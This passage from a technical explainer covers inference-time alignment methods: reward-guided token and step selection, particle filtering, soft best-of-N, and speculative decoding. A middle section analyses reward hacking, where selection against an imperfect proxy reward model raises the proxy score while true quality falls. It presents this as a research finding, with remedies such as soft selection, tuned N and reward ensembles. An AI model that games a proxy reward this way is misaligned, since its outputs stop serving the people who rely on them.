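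The target model computes the probabilities of all tokens anyway, so generating candidates takes no extra computation, but scoring them does. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, scoring every option would take 50,000 reward evaluations per token written, so programs score only a shortlist. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for making a model follow its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), intervenes only among tokens that are already plausible under the target model.

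Scoring partial responses is a harder problem. ARGS (Khanov et al., 2024) applies an ordinary reward model, trained on complete responses, to partial text. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes the resulting signals as noisy. PARGS trains a reward model on partial responses, but assumes that every opening of a preferred response is also preferable. Controlled decoding (Mudgal et al., 2023) trains a model to predict the future reward from the text so far.

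Chittepu and colleagues compared all three on language models with 3 billion parameters, using 1,024 prompts from a safety dataset. For the Llama model, separate scoring models rated the answers from every token-level method as less helpful but more harmless than the unsteered model's. GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, rated controlled decoding much higher but still rated ARGS and PARGS as unhelpful. The judges differed partly because GPT-4o-mini tended not to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. Controlled decoding scored better than ARGS and PARGS overall in both evaluations, which the researchers attribute to its prediction of future reward.

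Lin and Zhang's *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (GGRO) intervenes at fewer places. GGRO measures the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is higher when the target model is less certain. Where entropy exceeds a threshold, GGRO uses the gradient of the reward model, which indicates how changing a token would affect the score, to choose one token to insert. The target model then continues generating until entropy exceeds the threshold again. GGRO repeats this several times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward. At the threshold Lin and Zhang preferred for safety, it inserted about one token in ten.

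The following results are for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The larger model had 8 billion parameters and the smaller one 3 billion. The times are for 100 questions with the larger model.

| Method | Unit of choice | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 3B | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | none | 44.1% | 39.5% | not reported |
| ARGS | token | 51.4% | 37.3% | 1,455 |
| CARDS | segment | 50.3% | 40.1% | 528 |
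| CBS | segment | 51.2% | 41.0% | 1,860 |
| GGRO | segment, with inserted tokens | 54.0% | 44.6% | 367 |
| Best-of-64 | whole response | 52.5% | 44.2% | 1,293 |

ARGS helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one, which also had a weaker reward model. It took almost 15 minutes per question but about two minutes per dialogue answer of at most 150 tokens, so token-level scoring is a burden mainly for long outputs. The gradient contributed little to GGRO's accuracy. Without it, the method scored 52.9% in a separate test with the larger model. Removing the gradient affected safety more, raising the attack success rate from 26% to 38%.

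The table also shows that an intermediate unit is not always better. CARDS and CBS, the two methods that choose among ordinary segments, did worse than best-of-64 with both models. The reward models in this test were trained on complete responses, which may put segment-level methods at a disadvantage.

### Why reasoning steps are the usual compromise

To compare the compute each option needs, suppose a solution has 500 tokens in ten equal steps, and the program considers 16 candidates at each choice.

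| One choice per | Tokens generated | Reward evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 500 | 8,000 |
| Step | 8,000 | 160 |
| Whole response | 8,000 | 16 |

Step-level selection generates as much text as whole-response selection but gives ten chances to discard a mistake. It needs one-fiftieth as many reward evaluations as token-level selection.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit of sampling step by step without assuming that steps are independent. It uses the ratio of a text's probability under the tilted distribution to its probability under the target model. If that ratio is at most 2 for each step, it can still reach 2¹⁰, or 1,024, over ten steps. Rejection sampling, which draws candidates and discards unsuitable ones, may then need about 1,024 attempts at the whole response. Sampling step by step needs only about two attempts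 per step, provided that the scores of partial solutions are exactly right.

Scores are never exactly right, and small errors can accumulate over many choices. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three equally likely tokens, a, b and c, where a response is acceptable if it contains no c. A correct guide would choose a and b equally often. A guide that overrates text ending in a by 10% would pick a 52.4% of the time. After ten choices, the total variation distance from the correct distribution is only about 0.06, but it is about 0.19 after 100 choices and about 0.55 after 1,000. This favours making ten choices over making 500. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that errors don't accumulate if the scores are consistent, meaning that they are the exact values for some other reward.

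Longer units also give a clearer signal. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) suggests adding up token-level rewards over sentences or steps, because the reward of a single token may be too noisy. A step in a maths solution is a natural unit because it usually contains a claim that can be right or wrong.

Other tasks may lack a suitable scorer. For user preferences, *REAR* (Zhang et al., 2026) avoids this problem by building the score from the language model's own probabilities. For each token, it computes the log-probability with and without the user's stated preference in the prompt and combines the two. The score is the sum of these values over tokens, so it can rank a segment as easily as a complete response.

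### Why tilting each step differs from tilting the whole response

In the simple model above, tilting every symbol gives the same distribution as tilting the whole response because the symbols are independent. In real text, an early step changes which later steps are available, and a rule based only on the current step's score doesn't account for this.

The exact rule for choosing a token also holds for steps. Each candidate's probability is proportional to its probability under the target model times V, the average of exp(β × final reward) over everything the model might write afterwards. Soft best-of-N over steps replaces V with exp(β × PRM score). Even if the PRM perfectly predicts the average final reward, this generally differs from V, because V takes the exponential of each reward before averaging.

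Suppose a problem has two steps. The first step is either F or G, and the target model chooses each half the time. After F, the final reward is always 0.6. After G, it is 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the second step. A perfect PRM scores F at 0.6 and G at 0.5.

| First step | PRM score | exp(2 × score) | V at β = 2 | Probability, step rule | Probability, exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
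| F | 0.6 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| G | 0.5 | 2.72 | 4.19 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The step rule chooses F more often, while the exact rule chooses G more often. They differ because the PRM's score describes what happens if the target model continues without steering, but the second step will be steered too. At β = 2, steering the second step raises the chance of reward 1 after G from 50% to 88%. The step rule loses little at this β, with an average reward of 0.73 against 0.76 for the exact rule. The loss is large at β = 10, where the exact rule chooses G 96% of the time and averages 0.99, while the step rule chooses F 73% of the time and averages 0.71.

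The step rule can also be too greedy. Suppose the final reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a step leads to a correct answer with probability p. Then V equals 1 + p(e^β − 1). At β = 20, as in Geuter and colleagues' experiments, the exact rule gives a step with p = 0.9 about 1.8 times the weight of a step with p = 0.5. The step rule applies the same β to the PRM scores and gives it e⁸, or about 3,000, times the weight. For rewards of this kind and a large β, weighting the candidates by the PRM score itself would come closer to the exact rule.

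V cannot be computed exactly for real text, so researchers approximate it, typically by sampling completions of many partial texts and training a model to predict the exponentiated reward. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) likewise uses a learned reward model in place of the ideal look-ahead function. Such an approximation can fail even when its error is bounded. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the score is correct but one step late, so it is the same for all candidates at the current step, and the steered model behaves exactly like the target model. To address this, their algorithm sometimes deletes the latest step and tries again, with probabilities set by the scores.

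### Carrying several partial solutions forward

Soft best-of-N over steps keeps one candidate at each step and draws the next N candidates from it. If the kept candidate is wrong, all later candidates build on its mistake. Particle methods, also known as sequential Monte Carlo or particle filtering, instead carry N partial solutions, called particles, through the whole problem.

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, use the following procedure:

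1. The target model starts N solutions by writing one step of each.
2. A PRM scores each partial solution.
3. The program turns the N scores into probabilities with the softmax function and draws N times from the partial solutions, with replacement. Promising ones may appear several times and weak ones may vanish.
4. The target model adds one step to each survivor, and the process returns to the scoring stage until all solutions are finished.

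With four particles scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the selection probabilities are 0.34, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.17. The lowest-scoring solution still has about an even chance of surviving the round. Beam search, the closest alternative, always keeps the top scorers. Puri and colleagues argue that random selection handles an imperfect PRM better because it doesn't treat the scores as exact. Particles can also help when a mistake lowers the PRM's score only at a later step, because the program can still replace the faulty solution with one that took another path.

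The tests of the method used a budget of 64 generated solutions per problem and a PRM with 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) runs several beam searches in parallel.

| Target model | One greedy answer | Best-of-64 | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
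| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

Particle filtering scored highest for all four models, but its advantage over best-of-64 was 13 to 16 points for the general-purpose Llama models and only 3 to 4 points for the models specialised in mathematics. It also scored highest on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, though that set has only 30 problems and it solved just one or two more than DVTS. The budget counts generated solutions but not the PRM's computation, and the PRM was larger than two of the models it steered. The paper lists the delay from running a reward model as a limitation.

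In a test on 100 problems, giving the PRM the whole partial solution as a single block worked better than taking the minimum, the product or the last of the separate step scores.

This procedure does not sample from the tilted distribution. The standard algorithm, which Golowich and colleagues analyse, weights each particle by its new score divided by its score before the latest step, so each step counts only for the change it made. Puri and colleagues weight each particle by its current score at every round, which rewards a strong opening repeatedly.

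For the standard algorithm, Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the desired distribution is at most

√( H² × C × (1 + χ²) / N )

Here H is the number of steps and C is the largest factor by which exact guidance raises the probability of any step. The chi-square divergence χ² measures the PRM's error, and it grows quickly where the PRM underrates partial solutions that deserve a high probability. By this bound, doubling the number of steps quadruples the particles needed, whereas the number needed for whole responses can grow exponentially. The bound is so loose that, for ten steps, C = 2 and a perfect PRM, it requires 20,000 particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1. Even with a perfect PRM, the standard algorithm needs a number of particles that grows at least as fast as √H, although choosing one step at a time would then be exact with a single solution. Adding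 rejection sampling removes this flaw.

Repeated selection also reduces variety. Even if all 64 particles have equal scores, one round of drawing with replacement drops about 37% of them, and after enough rounds all the survivors may share the same early steps. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) addresses this loss of variety with a modified method, Entropic Particle Filtering.

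Golowich and colleagues ran particle filtering and best-of-N 100 times on each MATH500 problem, with N = 32, and particle filtering was more accurate on most problems. However, their measure of PRM error did not predict which problems had high accuracy, and larger errors often accompanied higher accuracy. In separate tests where they knew the correct distribution, the same kind of error did predict how far the samples were from it. Sampling the intended distribution more faithfully therefore does not guarantee more correct answers.

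## Does soft selection reduce reward hacking?

Soft best-of-N can reduce reward hacking when the highest scores are misleading, provided β suits the reward model. It selects the top-scoring candidate less often, which limits the damage when that candidate's score is wrong, but it does not make the reward model more accurate. In experiments, soft selection keeps results from getting worse as N grows. There is little evidence that it does better than best-of-N with a well-chosen, smaller N.

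### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose four candidates are equally good, each with a true reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores each one 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal probability. A single candidate's score is right on average. The highest of the four scores is 0.7 unless all four are too low, which happens one time in 16, so it is 0.175 too high on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated the item's value.

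Real candidates also differ in quality. Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. On average, half of the winner's score is then true reward and half is error.

| N | Average score of the winner | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
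| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

The overestimate grows with N, but so does the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this always happens when the true reward and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed. Softening can only do harm then, because the candidate with the highest score also has the highest expected true reward.

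*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term overoptimization only for the worse case in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. This can happen when the reward model overrates a particular kind of output. Suppose again that the reward model in the running example is accurate about steps A and B but gives step C, whose true reward is 0, a score of 1.0.

| N | Average score under best-of-N | Average true reward |
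|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

A few candidates help, because best-of-N prefers B to A. With 16 candidates, C usually appears, and it wins every time it does.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 pairs of responses labelled by this larger model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy reward and the true reward.

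The true reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the following formula fitted the curve:

true reward = d × (a − b d), where d = √(KL divergence from the target model)

The reward is relative to the unsteered model's average, and a and b are constants for each proxy. The formula peaks at d = a/(2b). At twice that d, where the divergence is four times as large, the gain is zero. The researchers chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10.

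Larger proxies and more training data gave higher true rewards. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a closely related formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

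In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, which restrains optimisation much as a small β does. The penalty made the true reward level off earlier, but at any given divergence the true reward was no higher than without it. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Softening might similarly be just a way of optimising less.

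### Choosing N or β to stop before the fall

Khalaf and colleagues study this possibility for best-of-N and soft best-of-N. They call the setting at which the true reward peaks the hacking threshold, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for it. One of their examples is simple enough to work out exactly. Let u be a candidate's percentile by proxy score, and let the true reward be proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. The true reward rises until about the 92nd percentile and then drops to zero at the top. The average true reward of best-of-N is

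N / [0.0294 × (N + 12)(N + 13)]

| N | 1 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

Best-of-256 is worse than a single draw. Soft best-of-256, applied to the percentiles with β ≈ 14, averages about 0.67. Softening therefore recovers nearly all of the loss, but best-of-12 does slightly better with about a twentieth of the candidates.

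HedgeTune needs a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and searches for the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. For soft best-of-N, this is the β at which the covariance between true reward and proxy percentile, weighted by selection probability, averages zero across candidate sets. Up to that point, shifting probability toward higher proxy scores still increases the average true reward.

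The search is easy if the curve has only one peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for best-of-N, any bounded true reward gives a curve with at most one peak or trough, but this is too general. Their proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with N. A true reward with one hump near the 67th percentile and an equally high one near the 99.95th is a counterexample. Its average under best-of-N peaks at 0.68 when N = 2 or 3, falls to about 0.18 at N = 70, and returns to 0.68 near N = 2,000. The curve does have a single peak if the true reward rises and then falls only once as the percentile increases. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover soft best-of-N, for which the search was also numerically unstable.

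Their first experiment used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, written by a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers used a trained reward model's scores as the true reward and built a proxy that reversed the order of the best responses, which is where softening helps most. They measured how often the chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10%. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best β improved this measure by about 10% over best-of-N from N ≈ 50 onward.

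In the second experiment, the proxies' errors arose from training. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, either correctly or with 25% of the labels wrong. They used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Wrong labels and smaller training sets made hacking more pronounced. Where the true reward rose and then fell under best-of-N, soft best-of-N with a suitable β reached the same peak and then stayed almost level as N grew. Some proxies reduced the true reward from the start, and for these the best choice was β = 0, which means no steering. With others, the true reward fell or stayed flat before rising at large N, so a developer who stopped at the first decline would have missed the later gain.

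These results support softening as protection against choosing too large an N. But choosing β well requires some access to the true reward, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every candidate. A more direct remedy would be to use the same data to estimate the average true reward at each proxy percentile, then rank candidates by that estimate. In the example with a closed formula, best-of-64 with corrected scores would average about 0.99. Both this correction and a β tuned on old prompts assume that the relation between percentile and quality is the same for new prompts.

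### A regret bound that favours softening

Aminian and colleagues compare best-of-N with soft best-of-N through their regret, the difference between the highest possible true reward and the average true reward of the method's outputs. They replace both true and proxy rewards with percentiles under the target model. A reward model that ranks every response correctly therefore has no error, whatever its scale. They measure the error of other models by

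ε_β = (1/β) × log( average of exp(β × (true reward − proxy reward)²) )

where the average is over the target model's responses. When β is near zero, this is the ordinary mean squared error. As β grows, it approaches the largest squared error on any response. Let p_proxy be the probability that one response from the target model has the highest possible proxy reward, and p_true the corresponding probability for the true reward. The regret of soft best-of-N is then at most

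√ε_β × (1/√p_proxy + 1/√p_true) + √(2 log(1 + (1/p_proxy − 1)/N)) + log(1/p_true)/β

The first term is the loss from trusting an inaccurate reward model, and it grows with β. The second comes from the limited number of candidates. The third is the loss from not always taking the best candidate, and it shrinks as β grows. For best-of-N, the third term disappears and the first contains the largest error, ε_∞. When N is large, soft best-of-N has the smaller bound if, for some β, it reduces the first term by more than the third term adds. This requires a reward model that is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong. If the reward model is perfect, best-of-N has the smaller bound.

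The condition compares upper bounds on regret, which can be very loose. Aminian and colleagues consider a case with 256 candidates, where p_proxy and p_true are both 0.05 and the reward model gets 5% of its right-or-wrong judgements wrong. The bound is about 5.2 for soft best-of-N at the best β, which is 1.9, and about 9.3 for best-of-N. Regret cannot exceed 1 on this scale, so neither bound limits it. The problem is worse for long responses. If the best response has a probability of one in a million, the first term is below 1 only when √ε_β is under 0.0005.

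Their experiment provides more direct evidence. A model with 1 billion parameters answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and GPT-4o rated the harmlessness of the selected answers. With a strong reward model, using more candidates raised the normalised harmlessness score from about 0.5 to about 0.85. With a weak reward model, best-of-N scores fell at large N, and soft best-of-N avoided part of the decline. However, all scores with the weak reward model were between about 0.48 and 0.52, so both the decline and the benefit of soft selection were small. The instructions to GPT-4o were also inconsistent, because they defined scores of 0, 1 and 2 but asked for 1, 2 or 3. The researchers chose β by trying a range of values (grid search).

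### A pessimistic alternative

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies which method gives the best guarantee when the reward model is imperfect. It measures each method's regret against a better distribution of responses. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over the target model's own responses, and let C be 1 plus the chi-square divergence of the better distribution from the target model. C is large when the target model rarely produces the good responses. No method that relies only on samples, their probabilities and the reward model's scores can guarantee a regret smaller than √C × ε, up to a constant factor.

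Best-of-N does not always reach this limit. Ignoring logarithms and constants, its regret bound has one term that falls as C/N and another that grows as √N × ε. The best N balances the two and gives a regret of order ε^(2/3) when C is moderate. With ε = 0.001, that is about 0.01, ten times the limit. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases no choice of N improves on this order. Gui and colleagues found best-of-N nearly optimal, which is compatible with this result because they measured success by the same reward that selected the output. Best-of-N does come close to Huang and colleagues' limit under the stricter condition that no good response is much rarer in the target model than in the comparison distribution.

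Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalises chi-square divergence instead of KL divergence. It works as follows:

1. The program draws N responses and scores them.
2. It gives a response with score r a weight of (r − λ)/c, or zero if this is negative. It chooses the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1, while the developer chooses c, the strength of the penalty.
3. It considers candidates one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. If it rejects them all, it outputs one more ordinary draw.

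Theorem 4.1 concerns rewards between 0 and a known maximum R. If N is at least about R/c, apart from a logarithmic factor, the regret is at most a constant times

√C × ε + c × C + ε²/c

Setting c = ε/√C makes all three terms equal and reaches the limit. With c fixed, the guarantee holds however many candidates are added, whereas the regret of best-of-N can grow. Developers usually don't know ε or C, so they still have to tune c.

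The theorem also counts against soft best-of-N, which approaches a distribution tilted by an exponential of the reward as N grows. Huang and colleagues point out that such a distribution can miss the optimal rate no matter what β is. At β = 20, a step scored 1.0 gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of a step scored 0.5. Under the linear rule with λ = 0, it gets only twice the weight, so one badly overrated step can do less damage. Aminian and colleagues' bound does not contradict this, because it uses a stricter measure of the reward model's error.

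In the experiments, the pessimistic rule's advantage was usually small. Huang and colleagues used Phi-3-Mini as the target model on grade-school maths (GSM8K), maths and chemistry exam questions (MMLU) and competition maths (MATH). Each cell shows the percentage gain in accuracy over the unsteered model, first for the pessimistic rule with the best c and then for best-of-8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
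|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The margins of error were about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other tests, so the only clear difference is for the weakest reward model on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues also tuned c for the pessimistic rule while holding best-of-N at a very large N. They suggest that the advantage doesn't show up on tasks with right-or-wrong answers because, under their theory, best-of-N is nearly optimal for such tasks. When Aminian and colleagues ran the pessimistic rule in their harmlessness test, it performed about as well as soft best-of-N.

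### Errors that no β removes

Soft best-of-N doesn't always pick the highest-scoring candidate, but it still favors higher scores. As the number of candidates grows, it approaches the distribution tilted by the reward the program uses, so even unlimited candidates don't remove a systematic error in that reward. In the example where the reward model wrongly praises step C, the tilted distribution's average true reward is already below the unsteered model's at β = 2, and it falls to 0.11 at β = 5. No positive β matches the unsteered model's average true reward, while best-of-3 slightly exceeds it.

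Improving the score itself can help where softening cannot. A reward ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models and combines the results, for example by averaging. Errors that differ between the models partly cancel, but errors that all the models share do not. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, averaging four reward models with independent errors raises the true reward of best-of-16 from 1.25 to 1.58, compared with 1.77 for a perfect reward model. If half of each model's error variance is common to all four, the true reward rises only to 1.39.

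Reward models trained on similar data are likely to share mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) reports that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. An ensemble also multiplies the number of reward evaluations, which matters most when a program scores every step.

### Newer reward models

Overoptimisation also occurs with recent reward models. In tests published in 2026, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* used the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 to choose among 2 to 48 complete answers to difficult exam questions. The accuracy of best-of-N rose at first and then declined, while the average reward kept rising. Even best-of-64 remained well ahead of the unsteered model, however. The paper's own method, GGRO, kept improving with more computation, but it does more than choose among samples, so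 its result provides little evidence about soft selection.

None of these experiments used a process reward model to choose among reasoning steps, so the results may not carry over to that setting, where errors can accumulate from step to step. The protection from softening also depends on β. At β = 20, which Geuter and colleagues use for guided speculative inference, soft selection picks a step scored 0.9 over a single alternative scored 0.8 in 88% of draws, and over one scored 0.7 in 98%. Soft selection at that setting is close to best-of-N unless the scores are nearly equal, so it offers little protection against a bad step that the reward model rates well above the others.

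## How does speculative decoding save time, and why does it not simply speed up best-of-N?

Speculative decoding can generate a single response two to three times faster. A small draft model proposes tokens, and the target model checks several of them at once. The output follows the same distribution as ordinary generation, so the method doesn't favor responses with higher reward, and best-of-N still needs all N candidates. The speedup comes from computing capacity that sits idle while a chip generates one response. Best-of-N already uses much of that capacity by generating its candidates in parallel, which leaves less for speculative decoding.

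### Why checking tokens is faster than writing them

To produce one token, the hardware has to read all of the model's weights from memory, but it does little arithmetic with each one. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) point out in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* that a sequence therefore cannot receive tokens faster than the hardware can read the whole model. Their target model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and took 14.1 milliseconds per token on 16 specialised chips.

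The target model cannot write five tokens in one pass, because the probabilities for the fifth depend on the first four. But if something else supplies the five tokens, the target model can compute its probability for each of them in one pass. The chip reads the weights and its stored record of the earlier text only once, and the extra arithmetic uses capacity that would otherwise be idle. Checking a few tokens therefore takes about as long as writing one.

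### Drafting and checking

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen and colleagues independently developed the same procedure:

1. The draft model writes k tokens, one after another, and the program records its probability π_S for every possible token at each position.
2. The target model processes all k tokens in one pass. This gives its own probabilities π_B at the same positions and at the next one.
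3. Going from left to right, the program accepts each drafted token t with probability min(1, π_B(t)/π_S(t)). At the first rejection it stops and discards the remaining draft.
4. It replaces the rejected token with a draw from the leftover distribution, which is max(0, π_B − π_S) rescaled to add up to 1. If it accepted all k tokens, it draws one more from the target model's probabilities for the next position.

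Each pass adds at least one token, so the target model never needs more passes than in ordinary generation.

Suppose A, B and C from the running example are now single tokens, and the draft model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Token | Target | Draft | Chance of acceptance if drafted | Drafted and accepted | Drawn as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
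| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The draft model proposes A too often, so the program rejects a quarter of its A's. The leftover distribution contains only B and C, the tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely. The acceptance rate is 0.8, and the last column equals the target model's probabilities.

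### Why the output follows the target model exactly

The same thing happens for any two distributions. The probability that the draft model proposes t and the program accepts it is

π_S(t) × min(1, π_B(t)/π_S(t)) = min(π_S(t), π_B(t))

The sum of this over all tokens is the acceptance rate α, so the program rejects with probability 1 − α. The leftover distribution is proportional to max(0, π_B(t) − π_S(t)), which equals π_B(t) − min(π_S(t), π_B(t)). These values add up to 1 − α, so rescaling them means dividing by 1 − α. The probability of rejecting a token and then drawing t as the replacement is therefore

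(1 − α) × [π_B(t) − min(π_S(t), π_B(t))] / (1 − α) = π_B(t) − min(π_S(t), π_B(t))

The probabilities of the two ways of producing t add up to π_B(t). This holds at every position given the text before it, and the extra token after a fully accepted draft comes directly from the target model. A whole response therefore has the same probability as it would under the target model alone.

The proof holds for any draft model. A poor one slows the method but doesn't change the output distribution, and tokens it never proposes can still appear as replacements for rejected ones. The acceptance rate equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the draft and target models' distributions.

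In practice, rounding errors cause small differences between the outputs of speculative decoding and ordinary generation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that the outputs were not always identical even when both methods always took the most likely token. Ordinary generation also varied on its own, with an average response length between 674 and 737 tokens depending only on how many requests ran together.

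### How many tokens each pass yields

The program reaches the second drafted token only if it accepts the first, the third only if it accepts the first two, and so on. If each token has the same chance α of acceptance, independently of the others, one pass of the target model yields on average

1 + α + α² + … + α^k = (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. With α = 0.8 and k = 4, that is about 3.4. Longer drafts add less and less, and the yield never exceeds 1/(1 − α), or 5 tokens.

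The speedup is smaller than the number of tokens generated per target pass, because the draft model also takes time. If drafting one token takes a fraction c of the time of a target pass, the speedup is the number of tokens generated per pass divided by 1 + kc, where k is the number of tokens drafted. Liu and colleagues measured an acceptance rate of 75% on grade-school maths and a c of about 0.125 for a draft model paired with a 70-billion-parameter target. For one paired with an 8-billion-parameter target, the acceptance rate was higher, at 81%, but c was about 0.375. With three drafted tokens, the formula gives a speedup of 2.0 for the larger target and 1.4 for the smaller one.

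*Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (Bozorgkhoo and Molybog, 2026) measured acceptance rates of 0.52 to 0.79 for pairs of open models, so a rate of 0.8 is near the upper end. The measured rates correspond to 2.0 to 3.3 tokens per pass at k = 4. Chen and colleagues measured speedups of 1.9 to 2.5 times with Chinchilla.

*Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues, 2024) improves the acceptance rule by judging the drafted block as a whole. Suppose that at every position the target model gives A a probability of 1/3 and B 2/3, while the draft model gives A 2/3 and B 1/3. The standard rule rejects a drafted A half the time. But the sequence AB has probability 2/9 under both models, so there is no reason to reject it. With two drafted tokens, the standard rule accepts 10/9 of a token on average and block verification accepts 11/9. Block verification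 preserves the target distribution, and no other rule that does so within this procedure yields more tokens on average. It reduced running time by a modest 5–8%.

### Why best-of-N gains little

Speculative decoding is safe to use because it samples exactly from the target model's distribution, so the reward has no influence on its output. In the running example, the reward model gives C the highest score, but speculative decoding still outputs C 10% of the time. Best-of-N therefore needs as many candidates as before. Accepting drafts according to their reward would change that, but it would require a different acceptance rule and a different guarantee.

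Speculative decoding could still generate each of the N candidates faster, and selecting among them would give the same results. Whether it is faster depends on the batch size, the number of sequences a chip processes together, which is already 16 when one user runs best-of-16. Each reading of the weights serves the whole batch, so as the batch grows, ordinary generation uses more of the idle arithmetic capacity and leaves less for speculative decoding.

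Speculative decoding uses the same arithmetic capacity as best-of-N. With an acceptance rate of α = 0.8 and k = 4 drafted tokens, the target model checks five positions to produce an average of 3.4 tokens, which takes about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token as ordinary generation. The extra arithmetic doesn't slow generation while there is idle capacity. Once arithmetic limits the speed, speculative decoding runs at about two thirds the speed of ordinary generation, even if the draft model takes no time.

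Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Speculative Decoding*, using a target model with 72 billion parameters on four GPUs. They compared ordinary generation with EAGLE-2, whose draft network reuses the target model's internal features. According to *EAGLE-2* (2024), the method drafts a tree of alternatives, so the program may accept another branch when it rejects a token. The method also adapts the tree's shape to the text. The table gives tokens per second for the whole batch.

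| Batch size | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 60 | 428 | 750 | 1,239 | 1,763 |
| EAGLE-2 | 200 | 810 | 830 | 910 | 980 |
| Speedup | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

If N candidates behave like N separate requests, EAGLE-2 would speed up best-of-16 by about 11% but make best-of-64 take almost twice as long. The first row also shows that best-of-N adds less waiting time than its computation suggests. When 16 sequences run together, each receives about 47 tokens per second, compared with 60 for a sequence running alone, so best-of-16 takes only about 28% longer than one response. The main drawback of best-of-N is that it uses hardware capacity that could have served other users. Speculative decoding shortens the wait by using more of that capacity, so it does little to fix this.

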